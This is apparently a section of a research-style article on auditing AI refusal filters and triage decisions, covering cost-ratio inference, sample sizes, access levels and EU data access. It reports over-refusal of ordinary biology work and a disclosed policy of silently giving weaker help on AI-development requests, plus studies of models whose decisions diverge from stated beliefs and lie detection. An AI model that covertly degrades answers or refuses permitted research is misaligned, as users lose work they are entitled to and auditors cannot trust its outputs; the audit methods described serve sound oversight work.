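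An auditor could test whether a filter responds to danger or to topic by writing a series of prompts on one biology topic, ranging from a schoolbook question to a laboratory protocol. If the filter responds to danger and has a low cut-off, its block rate should rise as the prompts become more dangerous, and the most harmless questions should get through. If it responds to the topic, the block rate should be high throughout and drop only when the prompts leave biology. The auditor would need to repeat the test on several topics, because some may be on the operator's list of dual-use fields and others not.

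LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, has published the closest thing to such a comparison. It ran Fable 5.1 on its own biology benchmarks for 10,552 attempts. The model nearly always refused tasks about pathogens, such as how viruses escape the immune system. It also refused to interpret disease-related changes in human genomes, where the danger is much less obvious. But it never refused tasks about zebrafish or mice, and it counted genetic differences when the task didn't require interpreting them.

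This pattern looks more like a boundary between topics than a threshold for danger. It also doesn't match Anthropic's stated policy very well. The company said in September that research and development in the life sciences would still go to its weaker models, and an analysis of zebrafish chromatin is surely research. Either the rules in use are narrower than the public description, or the filter misses a class of requests that the company meant to divert.

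LatchBio's results also show that the same prompt may get different decisions in different harnesses, the programs that let a model run commands and read files. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Anthropic's Claude Code. The tasks were the same, so the policy line is unlikely to explain the gap. The filter may receive different text from each harness, or the operator may apply different settings to each harness.

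Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had started work, typically after four commands and often once it had opened a data file. A filter that checks every step has more chances to stop a long task than a short one. If each step independently had a 5% chance of triggering the filter, it would stop 5% of one-step tasks and 40% of ten-step tasks at the same threshold. LatchBio found that the model refused all of its longest tasks. An auditor who compares refusal rates per task could conclude that the filter is stricter on some tasks when those tasks are only longer.

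A company can change its policy line and its threshold in the same release, as Anthropic did with its cybersecurity filter for Fable 5.1. The company began to allow searches for software vulnerabilities and told users of Claude Code to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. But it also writes that it chose a wider safety margin for this model because the model is better at hacking. Part of the drop came from permitting work that the filter used to divert, so an outsider who saw only the 60% figure might wrongly conclude that Anthropic had become more willing to let harmful requests through.

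Access programmes make the distinction harder still. Vetted life scientists can use Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with safeguards that permit professional research. This could reflect a separate policy for vetted users, but a single probability threshold for everybody could produce much the same behaviour. If vetting reduces the share of harmful requests from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, a request from a vetted scientist has to look about 100 times more suspicious to reach the same probability of harm.

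## Inferring the cost of errors from a model's own probabilities

Test prompts can reveal how readily a system acts, but an auditor also needs the probability that action is warranted at the cut-off to calculate a cost ratio. A language model can state such probabilities itself. If it puts one patient's chance of an emergency at 10% and advises staying at home, then puts another's at 15% and advises going to hospital, its cut-off apparently lies between the two. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* to estimate how models weigh missed emergencies against needless hospital visits. The method requires only the model's replies, not outcomes, a base rate or internal scores, but it assumes that the model's decisions depend on the probability it states.

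### Two questions about each patient

The researchers gave a model a short description of a patient, such as a 58-year-old former smoker who had passed red urine once without pain. They asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs or possible actions. In a separate conversation, they gave the same description and asked whether the patient should go to the emergency department immediately, yes or no.

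In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar procedure on four diagnosis tasks, in which a model could diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. When they added a probability to the decision prompt, the models became more decisive and the implied costs of errors changed substantially. An auditor who asks for a probability and a decision together may therefore measure a threshold that the model doesn't apply in ordinary conversations.

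Suppose a model gives these invented answers about six patients.

| Patient | Stated probability of an emergency | Sent to hospital? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | No |
| B | 10% | No |
| C | 18% | Yes |
| D | 22% | No |
| E | 30% | Yes |
| F | 35% | Yes |

No single cut-off reproduces all six decisions, because C went to hospital and D didn't. The researchers therefore fit a curve that allows for some randomness. Let p be the stated probability and q the chance that the model sends the patient to hospital. In the logit model, which economists often use for choices, the log-odds of sending the patient equal the expected cost of holding back minus the expected cost of sending the patient:

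ln(q / (1 − q)) = p × C_miss − (1 − p) × C_FA.

The threshold is the stated probability at which q is 50% and the two expected costs are equal. For the six patients, the best fit has a C_FA of about 4.8 and a C_miss of about 19.2. This puts the threshold at 20%, so the model behaves as if a miss were four times as bad as a false alarm. The curve gives D a 62% chance of going to hospital, so a "no" for D isn't surprising.

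Only the ratio of the two costs is meaningful. The formula measures both costs in units of the randomness in the model's choices, so a model with costs of 48 and 192 and ten times as much randomness would send the same patients to hospital just as often. The auditor learns that the model treats a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, but not whether it treats either as serious.

The fit also requires cases on both sides of the threshold. If the model had sent all six patients to hospital, the auditor could conclude only that the threshold was probably below 5% and the cost ratio above 19.

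### Default priorities and stated ones

The patient descriptions came from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), which used them to test a medical version of ChatGPT. Each scenario had 16 variations, which changed the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether a barrier such as cost or transport made it harder to get care. In the triage study, Yamin and colleagues gave 1,248 of these descriptions to six models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5, and the Pro and Flash versions of DeepSeek V4. They ran each model at three levels of reasoning (roughly, how much the model works through a problem before it answers), for a total of 18 configurations.

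When the prompt gave no priorities, the configurations favoured avoiding misses, some moderately and others strongly. The ratio varied between models and between reasoning levels of the same model, so a clinic that lowers the reasoning level to save money might change its triage policy without noticing. A single threshold on the stated probability generally reproduced 80% to 100% of a configuration's decisions.

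The researchers then told the models how much worse one error was than the other, using seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1, and estimated the ratio again from the new decisions. GPT and DeepSeek models followed the instruction closely when reasoning was on, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly adjusted their thresholds when reasoning was off. The Claude models adjusted their thresholds in the right direction at every reasoning level but not far enough, especially at the extreme ratios.

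These results support the method, since a calculation that recovers the ratio stated in the prompt is probably measuring something real. But the prompt also told the model to use the probabilities to minimize expected cost. A model that can do this when instructed doesn't necessarily do it when a user simply asks whether to go to hospital, so the default ratios are less well supported than the ones recovered after an instruction.

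Asking a model for its cost ratio is easier but doesn't work well. In the diagnosis study, Yamin and colleagues asked four model configurations what costs they would use, and the answers generally exaggerated how much worse a miss was. Combined with the models' stated probabilities, these self-reported costs predicted 24% to 58% of decisions, while costs fitted to the decisions predicted 61% to 82%. Being fitted to the same decisions gave the fitted costs an advantage, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap because the researchers had only two ratios to adjust.

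Steering was less reliable in the same study than in the triage study. When told to use particular costs, GPT-5 moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. An auditor who finds that a model follows instructions about costs in one domain shouldn't assume it will in another.

### Did ChatGPT Health have the wrong threshold?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it within days. For each patient, it had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department. In 64 responses to clear emergencies, it recommended the emergency department 31 times (48%) and seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours the other 33 times.

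Yamin and colleagues argue that much of this failure came from the product's priorities rather than poor medical judgement. They report that it raised false alarms in about 10% of 512 non-emergencies, which they describe as a strong preference for saving resources. They tested GPT-5-mini, which the product reportedly ran on, and three other models with high reasoning. All four ranked patients well, with an AUROC between 0.95 and 0.99. The AUROC (area under the ROC curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-emergency.

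An auditor can check this explanation with the bell-curve model, in which the AUROC determines d'. An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a d' of about 2.3, while catching 48% of emergencies with 10% false alarms corresponds to a d' of only about 1.2.

| | d' | Emergencies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health as tested | 1.2 | 48% | 10% |
| AUROC of 0.95, same false-alarm rate | 2.3 | 85% | 10% |
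| AUROC of 0.95, same share of emergencies caught | 2.3 | 48% | 0.9% |
| ChatGPT Health's d', lower threshold | 1.2 | 95% | 66% |
| AUROC of 0.95, lower threshold | 2.3 | 95% | 25% |

A high threshold can't fully explain why ChatGPT Health missed emergencies. It caught 48% of them with a false alarm rate of 10%. If it had ranked patients as well as the models did, it could have caught the same share with a false alarm rate of about 1%. At its actual d', lowering the threshold enough to catch 95% of emergencies would also have sent two-thirds of the other patients to hospital.

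This conclusion doesn't depend much on the bell curves. However its scores are distributed, a system that catches 48% of emergencies at a 10% false-alarm rate can't have an AUROC above 0.948. Reaching that limit would require every emergency it caught to rank above every false alarm, and every emergency it missed to rank above all the remaining non-emergencies. Yamin and colleagues partly concede the point, acknowledging that the product caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would predict at the same false-alarm rate. They suggest that it may not have applied consistent priorities.

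A threshold that varies from case to case could in principle produce the gap, because it makes a system look worse at telling cases apart. But to reduce d' from 2.3 to 1.2, the threshold would have to vary about 1.6 times as much as the scores do within each group, which is a lot for a system answering standardized questions.

The gap may have more to do with asthma. The 64 responses covered only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The product missed 28 of the 32 asthma cases but only 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis cases. It missed none of 128 further cases of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection. With those included, it caught 83% of emergencies, which would raise its d' to about 2.2. The models would presumably score higher with these easier cases too, so including them doesn't close the gap, but it shows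 how much the estimate depends on the choice of cases.

In one asthma case, the product's explanation described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of inadequate breathing, but then discounted it. That looks more like a clinical misjudgement than a preference for keeping patients out of hospital, though such explanations don't always reflect what determined the answer.

The gap is smaller under a broader definition of emergency. When Yamin and colleagues also counted cases that doctors considered urgent but not certain to need the emergency department, the product caught 42% of emergencies with a false-alarm rate of 8%, which again gives a d' of about 1.2. The lowest AUROC among the four models was 0.88, which implies a d' of about 1.7. At the same false-alarm rate, a model with that d' would catch about 60%.

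The comparison is harder still because the product had four options, while the models answered yes or no. Suppose we assign a penalty of 1 to a needless emergency visit, 0.1 to a needless doctor's appointment, 10 to leaving a patient with a real emergency at home, and 2 to sending that patient to an appointment. A system that can only choose between home and hospital should send patients to hospital when the chance of an emergency is above 9%. If it can also suggest an appointment, it should send them to hospital only above 31%. A system with the same priorities would therefore look much less cautious in the four-option test, where all 33 misses were patients whom the product told to see a doctor within two days.

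Telling GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit raised the share of emergencies it sent to hospital by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless visits. Lowering the threshold for sending patients to hospital usually increases needless visits, so the lack of an increase suggests that the instruction also made the model's decisions more consistent with its probabilities.

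Nobody can now settle the matter by testing the original product, because the version Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available and OpenAI hasn't disclosed its hidden instructions or exact configuration. The product's published decisions agreed most closely with those of GPT-5-mini at medium and high reasoning, which makes that model a sensible stand-in, but Yamin and colleagues say they did not aim to audit the product. Newer models may also do better. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk respiratory cases.

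### When the stated probabilities are wrong

By default, GPT-5-mini weighted misses more heavily than false alarms, yet the product built on it missed half of the emergencies. The four-option format may explain part of this discrepancy. Another possible explanation is that GPT-5-mini outputs low probabilities even for seriously ill patients.

The fitted threshold is expressed in the model's own probabilities, which can differ from the true ones. Suppose a model sends patients to hospital when it puts the chance of an emergency above 20%, but half of the patients it puts at 20% actually have an emergency. The 20% threshold implies that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. But the true probability at that threshold is 50%, so the effect on patients is the same as if the model treated the two errors as equally bad.

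An auditor needs both figures to suggest a remedy. If the ratio on the model's own scale is four, as the operator wants, telling the model to give misses more weight would offset its bad estimates only by making it weight misses too heavily. It would be cleaner to fix the estimates or adjust the cut-off to allow for them.

In the triage study, most models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, and those from weaker models fell within a narrow range. Yamin and colleagues propose that a hospital choose the cost ratio it wants, have doctors review a sample of cases, and find the cut-off in the model's stated probability that minimizes the total cost of errors. For a ratio of four, that cut-off might be 8%. This works as long as the model still ranks patients well and the relationship between its estimates and real emergencies stays stable.

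However, the hospital then needs to know which patients were emergencies, which the two-question method did not require. The answer also depends on how the policy defines an emergency. Under the strict definition, 64 of 576 cases were emergencies, while under the broader one, 640 of 1,248 were. A stated probability of 20% can't be accurate for both definitions, so the same decisions give two different probability thresholds.

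A cautious model can look reckless if it is overconfident. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that a model could complete about half of them. The models overestimated their chances of success, but their decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, and many of the models were averse to risk.

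Suppose such a model accepts a contract only if it estimates its chance of success at 60% or more, but succeeds at 40% of the contracts to which it assigns 60%. Judged by its own probabilities, it treats accepting a contract it will fail as 1.5 times as bad as turning down one it could complete. An auditor who looked only at the results would calculate a ratio of 0.67 and conclude that the model gave too little weight to failure. Better probability estimates would improve this model's decisions more than an instruction to be careful.

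### Do decisions follow the stated probability?

A model outputs its probability and its decision as separate pieces of text, and the two may be unrelated. If they are, the fitted cost ratio is meaningless. Researchers have tried several approaches to this problem, with mixed results.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised tests that require no assumptions about the model's priorities. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model has inferred about a patient, then among patients given the same probability, those it diagnoses should be no more or less likely to be ill than the others. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 20% chance of having a disease and diagnoses it in 50 of them. If 15 of those 50 have the disease but only 5 of the other 50 do, the model's decisions used information that its stated probability left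 out. The tests also require that decisions shift consistently in one direction as the stated probability rises.

On the same four diagnosis tasks, the models' decisions contained information missing from their stated probabilities, though only a little for the strongest models. Passing the first test isn't enough, because a model that gave random probabilities and made random decisions would also pass.

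In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, positions in the party game Werewolf, and experiments in social science. They asked 16 questions about each case instead of relying on a single stated probability. One question asked for a numerical probability, two asked for a likelihood rating, and 13 asked for decisions, most of them with a stated threshold, error cost or betting payoff.

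They then looked for one hidden number per case, z, that could account for all 16 answers. They call z a belief, though they don't claim to have shown that a model has beliefs in the human sense. For a yes-or-no decision, the chance q of a yes is

ln(q / (1 − q)) = α + β × ln(z / (1 − z)),

where α and β differ between questions but not between cases. The decision threshold is the value of z at which q is 50%. To test the idea, they estimated z from a model's probability answers and used it to predict the decisions, and then did the reverse.

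For highly capable models, these predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. Allowing two hidden numbers per case didn't improve them. For the best models, the answer to the single probability question had over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. This supports using the simpler two-question method only for strong models, because weak models' stated probabilities were much less informative.

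Smolin and Wilder also compared thresholds across questions that should have had the same answer. For example, the correct threshold is 10% both when a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm and when a bet wins nine points or loses one. Among the three models they compared, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the correct thresholds under both wordings. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the question involved a bet, so an auditor would infer a different cost ratio from each wording.

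A good fit doesn't prove that the thresholds are at the right level, because Smolin and Wilder set the scale of z by assuming that the numerical answer equals z on average. If a model always stated half the probability it acted on, the fit could be almost as good, but the estimated thresholds would be about half their true values.

Another difficulty with the two-question method is that a model can reason its way to different estimates in different conversations. In an experiment with two models, Smolin and Wilder found that about half of the variation in the probabilities a model gave for the same case depended on which passage of reasoning preceded them. The probability a model gives in one conversation may therefore differ from the one it would have reached before making its decision in another.

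Random variation of this kind seems to have little effect on the estimated cost ratio. In the diagnosis study, Yamin and colleagues randomly altered the stated probabilities by about 10% on average, and the typical ratio changed by at most 2.5%. Averaging five answers instead of using one changed the ratios by less than 2%. But neither check would detect a model that consistently stated probabilities lower than the ones it acted on.

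Other experiments are less encouraging. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models exam questions that they could answer or skip. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost up to 100 points, and skipping scored zero. With a ten-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure, and with a 100-point penalty, at least 99%. But the models skipped hardly any more questions as the penalty rose, and their stated confidence barely changed. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

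On the hardest set of questions, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67%. With penalties of ten points or more, only 26% of its decisions were consistent with its stated confidence. When Wang and colleagues applied the correct threshold to the stated confidence themselves, all ten models scored better. So the stated confidence was useful, but the models didn't use it in their decisions. It was also much too high, because even with the correct threshold all ten averaged below zero, the score for skipping every question.

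GPT-5-mini's failure here may be specific to the task, since it followed stated costs in the triage study when reasoning was on. "Yes" and "no" are both ordinary answers to a question about going to hospital, but skipping an exam question means giving no answer, which a model's training may discourage. Refusing a request is arguably more like skipping a question than like triage, so an auditor who wants to estimate a chatbot's cost ratio for refusals should first check that its refusals change when the stated costs do.

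Small models can make decisions that contradict the probabilities they state in the same reply. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters for both a probability and a decision, and gave the cost of each error in the prompt. When the models answered directly, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted their stated probabilities. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced this to 5–8% for three of the larger models. Training on examples of coherent decisions also helped, but the models still made many mistakes on problems in an unfamiliar form.

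The same models changed their probabilities when costs appeared in the prompt, typically by 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain. This could mislead an auditor who tests whether a model follows instructions about costs. If a model sends more patients to hospital after being told that misses are ten times as bad as false alarms, it may have lowered its threshold or raised its estimate of how ill the patients are. The auditor can check by asking for the probability again with the costs in the prompt. In the diagnosis study, using probabilities from such prompts hardly changed the estimated costs, so the problem may be smaller for stronger models.

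The method also requires the same system to state the probability and make the decision, but deployed products sometimes split these tasks. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' test, ChatGPT Health sometimes showed a crisis helpline banner to a patient who described suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description contained only symptoms and in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. The triage advice was the same in all 32 responses. The banner's trigger apparently worked separately from the triage advice, so a probability stated by the chatbot would reveal little about the banner's threshold. The same applies to Claude Fable 5's biology filter, because a separate classifier decides which requests to divert.

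## How many cases, how much access and how often to repeat the audit

An auditor who infers a threshold from error rates needs enough cases to measure those rates well. Suppose a filter blocks 5% of harmless prompts, and an auditor wants to place this false-alarm rate within one percentage point at 95% confidence. For a rate p and a margin m, the number of prompts required is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²,

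or about 1,825 here. Halving the margin takes four times as many. Comparisons are expensive too. If the filter blocks 5% of harmless prompts in English and 7% in Tamil, the auditor needs about 2,200 in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Suppose instead that the auditor sends 300 harmless prompts and the filter blocks none. A filter that blocks 1% of harmless prompts would let all 300 through about 5% of the time, so the auditor can conclude only that the false-alarm rate is below about 1%. In general, n trials without an error put the upper limit at about 3/n, provided the trials are independent. If the 300 prompts are 30 questions in ten wordings each, and the filter treats every wording alike, they count as only 30 trials and the limit is about 10%.

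More prompts let an auditor estimate a cost ratio more precisely. The invented filter from the first section treats a miss as about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. With 100 prompts of each kind, an auditor who uses the bell-curve model and knows that 10% of real traffic is harmful could place the ratio only between about 1.6 and 6.8. With 1,825 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones, the range would be 2.6 to 4.2. But if the auditor knows only that between 5% and 20% of real traffic is harmful, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.5 to 7 even with unlimited prompts.

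### Why misses are harder to count

Suppose one in 1,000 real requests is harmful and the filter misses 20% of those. Estimating the miss rate to within five percentage points takes about 250 harmful requests, so reviewers would have to read about 250,000 requests chosen at random. If one in 100,000 requests is harmful, they would have to read about 25 million.

Reading only the requests that the filter let through hardly helps. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 that got through would contain about two misses. An auditor who found exactly two could conclude only that samples of that size contain between 0.2 and 7 misses on average. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they label one harmless request in 1,000 as harmful, they will add about ten false misses to the two real ones.

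Test prompts avoid the problem of a low base rate because the auditor can send as many harmful ones as necessary. But to show that a filter misses fewer than one in 1,000, the auditor needs to send about 3,000 different harmful prompts with no misses. Writing that many different prompts about biological weapons would be hard, and the result would still cover only the attacks the auditor had thought of.

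An auditor who can see scores can find misses by reading fewer requests. Of the invented filter's 200 misses, 150 are among the 1,500 requests that scored between its middle and loose cut-offs, so reviewers could find three-quarters of the misses by reading 17% of the requests it let through. They would still need to read a random sample of the rest, in case the filter gives some dangerous requests very low scores.

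### Stopping early and choosing better cases

If a filter blocks 8 of the first 20 harmless prompts, an auditor can tell that its false-alarm rate is above 5% without testing another 1,805. But an auditor who applies the usual 5% test after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, will report a difference about 19% of the time when none exists. Sequential tests use stricter stopping rules to allow for the repeated checks.

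Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, tried this on models that predict from census records whether someone earns over $50,000. They tested whether a gap between men and women exceeded five percentage points. After each query, their test calculates the logarithm of the ratio of the likelihood of the best-fitting explanation with a gap above five points to that of the best-fitting one with a gap of five points or less. The audit ends with a finding of violation if this log ratio rises to about 2.77, or of compliance if it falls to about −1.56. Otherwise, it ends without a verdict after 4,000 queries or when the cases run out.

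| What the auditor compares | True gap | Average queries, sequential test | Correct verdicts, sequential test | Queries, fixed sample | Correct verdicts, fixed sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision rates, first dataset | 17.2 points | 191 | 100% | 4,000 | 100% |
| Decision rates, second dataset | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% | 4,000 | 100% |
| Share of high earners identified, first dataset | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 20% | 3,362 | 100% |

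All the other sequential runs in the table ended without a verdict. Sequential testing did reduce the sample in the first row, but the comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because an auditor who had guessed the size of the gap could have planned a fixed sample of a few hundred. Sequential testing is useful because the auditor doesn't have to guess that size. It reduces the sample only a little when the gap is close to the tolerance, which is also when a regulator and a company are most likely to disagree.

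The two stopping values come from a classical test between two exact hypotheses, with nominal error rates of 5% and 20%. Pitsiorlas and colleagues don't claim those error rates hold exactly for their test. In one configuration outside the table, their test wrongly found a violation in 2 of 20 runs.

Auditors can also save queries by choosing informative cases. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) estimate how much better a model ranks cases for one group than for another, measured by the difference in AUROC. They train two small language models to reproduce every score the audited model has given so far, one with the largest possible gap between the groups and the other with the smallest. The true gap should lie between the two. The auditor then queries the audited model on the texts where the two small models differ most, and repeats this until the range is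 narrow.

For a hate-speech classifier that the researchers had deliberately biased, this method took 144 queries to bring the average error down to 0.02, compared with 5,956 for random sampling balanced across groups. For GPT-4.1-mini, which inferred people's occupations from short biographies, the method took 340 queries and random sampling took 1,748. The advantage was much smaller at a looser target of 0.05, where the method took 148 queries for GPT-4.1-mini and random sampling took 212.

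The method needs scores and a pool of texts with known answers (about 50,000 in each experiment), so it reduces the number of queries but not the amount of labelling. The calculated range contained the true gap over 95% of the time for the hate-speech classifier, but less often for GPT-4.1-mini, which the small models imitated less well. Hartmann and colleagues therefore advise treating the range in such cases as a working guide, not a guarantee.

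AUROC also measures performance across every possible cut-off, so the method as tested can't locate a threshold. The method could help an auditor check whether a filter separates harmful from harmless requests equally well in two languages, which the robust outcome test depends on.

To find a cut-off from refusals alone, an auditor could arrange 1,000 prompts from harmless to dangerous, test the middle one, discard the half that can't contain the cut-off, and repeat. This takes about ten prompts if the filter is perfectly consistent, but a chatbot that refuses inconsistently requires several attempts at each step. The auditor can't reuse these prompts to estimate a false-alarm rate, because they are mostly borderline cases.

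Sometimes no single auditor has enough realistic cases. Hospitals and employers hold them but can't share them freely. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each organisation query the model with its own cases and share only the counts. In a simulation of 20 auditors with very different cases, many got even the direction of the gap wrong on their own. Adding up the counts recovers the gap in the combined data. But two dishonest participants out of 22 could make an unfair model look fair, so the proposed system gives less weight to anyone whose counts are inconsistent from round to round.

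### What more access would add

Goyal, Cen and Ho tested how far extra data can make up for limited access. They trained neural networks as auditors on three tasks, varying the number of queries, the size of the network and how much of the audited model it could access.

In the first task, the auditor estimated the gap between two groups' average predictions. With reasonably large networks, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A false-alarm rate is also an average over outputs, so an auditor with a limited budget should probably ask for more queries before asking for access to the internals.

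The second task was to tell whether a developer had reported a model's real response or its response to a different input. The auditor did no better than guessing when it had only yes/no outputs, no matter how many queries it had. Raw scores and internal activations both helped.

In the third task, detecting lies by language models, 100 transcripts with access to one internal layer gave an AUROC of 0.92, slightly better than 3,000 transcripts without it (0.90). Using 3,000 transcripts with that access gave 0.98. But on kinds of lies the auditor hadn't trained on, even full access and the most data gave an average of only 0.67.

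The first two tasks used small classifiers with five inputs, so the exact figures won't apply to a commercial filter. Goyal and colleagues didn't test decision logs or internal documents, which matter more for thresholds than internal activations do.

| Access | What an auditor can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no outputs | Error rates, d' and c on the chosen prompts | The base rate, and so the probability threshold |
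| Scores as well | The score threshold, which lies between the highest score that passed and the lowest that didn't | What chance of harm that score represents in real traffic |
| Decision logs with scores, including cases the system left alone | Decision rates and, after review of a sample, the base rate and the probability threshold | Why the operator chose that threshold |
| Internal documents | The intended policy line, the configured cut-off, and when and why it changed | Whether the running system matches the documents |

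Logs that include scores are the most valuable for this purpose. By judging about 270 logged requests from a narrow band around the invented filter's cut-off, reviewers could estimate its 23% threshold to within five percentage points, without bell curves or a separate estimate of the base rate. By comparison, measuring the false-alarm rate alone takes 1,825 prompts.

Scores are less useful when an auditor treats them as a substitute for decisions, because a gap in average scores isn't the same as a gap in decisions. In the census experiments, Pitsiorlas and colleagues cut the average audit in the table's second row from 2,349 queries to 708 by comparing raw scores. But when they compared high earners in the same dataset, the audit usually reached a verdict with yes/no decisions and usually failed to with raw scores.

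Biswas and colleagues disregard operators' documents altogether, because companies write them and outsiders can't verify them. That seems too strict for a threshold audit, since only documents or interviews can show whether anyone chose a cut-off deliberately, and an auditor with logs could check the documents' other claims. An operator could also treat auditors differently from ordinary users, and then test prompts would not show how the filter treats those users.

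### Limits that users couldn't see

An auditor can count refusals only if they are visible. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in the system card (the technical document published with a model) that the model would identify requests about developing frontier AI models and give less effective help without notifying the user. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes how, after an outcry, Anthropic told the magazine WIRED that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make these limits visible. Flagged requests would now go openly to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and developers using Fable 5 through its programming interface would also get a reason.

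Anthropic explained that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust and take longer to build. It could aim invisible ones more narrowly and release the model quickly with "very few false positives". Outsiders had no practical way to check the false-positive claim, because users couldn't tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary bad one. An auditor would have recorded the weakened answer as an answered request.

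Detecting invisible limits takes far more requests than detecting visible ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose a system limits 2% of the programming requests in a test, and its success rate on those falls from 80% to 60%. If the limits are visible, an auditor who sends 150 requests has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If they are invisible, the only sign is a fall in the overall success rate from 80% to 79.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, the auditor would need to send about 160,000 requests to the limited system and the same number to an unlimited version, which outsiders seldom have access to.

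### Filters that change under the same name

Anthropic did not rename the model when it made these limits visible, or when it changed Fable 5's biology filter in August. Operators run filters on their own servers and can retune them at any time, so an audit describes one configuration on one date. Hartmann and colleagues say their own estimates hold only for "a particular snapshot in time".

An auditor can detect changes most efficiently by sending the same prompts each time. Suppose a filter blocks 50 of 1,000 harmless prompts in June and 70 of 1,000 in July. If the auditor used different prompts each month, the difference could be chance (p = 0.06). If the auditor used the same prompts, they can compare the two decisions on each one. Suppose 25 prompts went from answered to blocked and 5 went from blocked to answered. If the filter hadn't changed, a split that uneven would occur less than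 once in 1,000 times.

Chatbots don't always give the same answer to the same prompt, so the auditor should run the prompt set twice on the first day to see how many decisions change even when the system hasn't. A fixed set also becomes less useful over time, because the operator may train on it and users' requests change. Keeping the prompts private and replacing some of them at each audit reduces both problems while leaving enough of the same prompts to compare one audit with the next.

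How often to repeat the audit depends on how long a change can safely go unnoticed. An auditor who tested Fable 5 at its launch and again in early September would have seen only the combined effect of the June and August changes. A small daily check can catch changes between full tests. Suppose an auditor sends the system 50 borderline prompts each day, each of which it normally refuses half the time, and runs the full test whenever it refuses at least 35 or at most 15 of them. Chance alone would trigger the full test about once in five months. If the refusal rate rose to 70%, the check would have a better than even chance of detecting the change on any given day.

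Dated records let an auditor interpret such changes later. Each record should contain the exact prompt and full answer, the time, the model name and settings, any system prompt or harness, any reason the system gave for refusing, and which model replied. An auditor who stored only "refused" or "answered" in June couldn't later separate Fable 5's fallbacks from its own refusals. Full records also let someone else re-score the answers under a different definition of refusal.

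### Legal access to platforms' records

Test prompts can't replace decision logs, which operators rarely volunteer. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act may eventually force some operators to share them. Ohme and Seiling (2026) explain in *Finally, Access* that Article 40 covers services with at least 45 million users in the EU and offers two routes to data. Article 40(12) gives researchers access to publicly available data, while Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request other data, including moderation records, for studies of "systemic risks". Auditors need the second route because the public database of moderation decisions omits everything that platforms didn't act on.

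According to the European Commission (2025), vetted researchers must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, meet strict data-security standards and publish their results free of charge. A commercial auditor therefore can't apply alone. In the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), members of one team recount applying for TikTok data on October 28, 2025, the day the application portal opened. On February 19, 2026, they learned that they had failed five of the seven criteria. Among other things, they hadn't proved that they met the security requirements.

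National regulators had received 49 applications from researchers for data access by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) cites a Commission official who said no researcher had obtained access by then. Regulators still hadn't approved any applications four months later, according to a keynote by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS, summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

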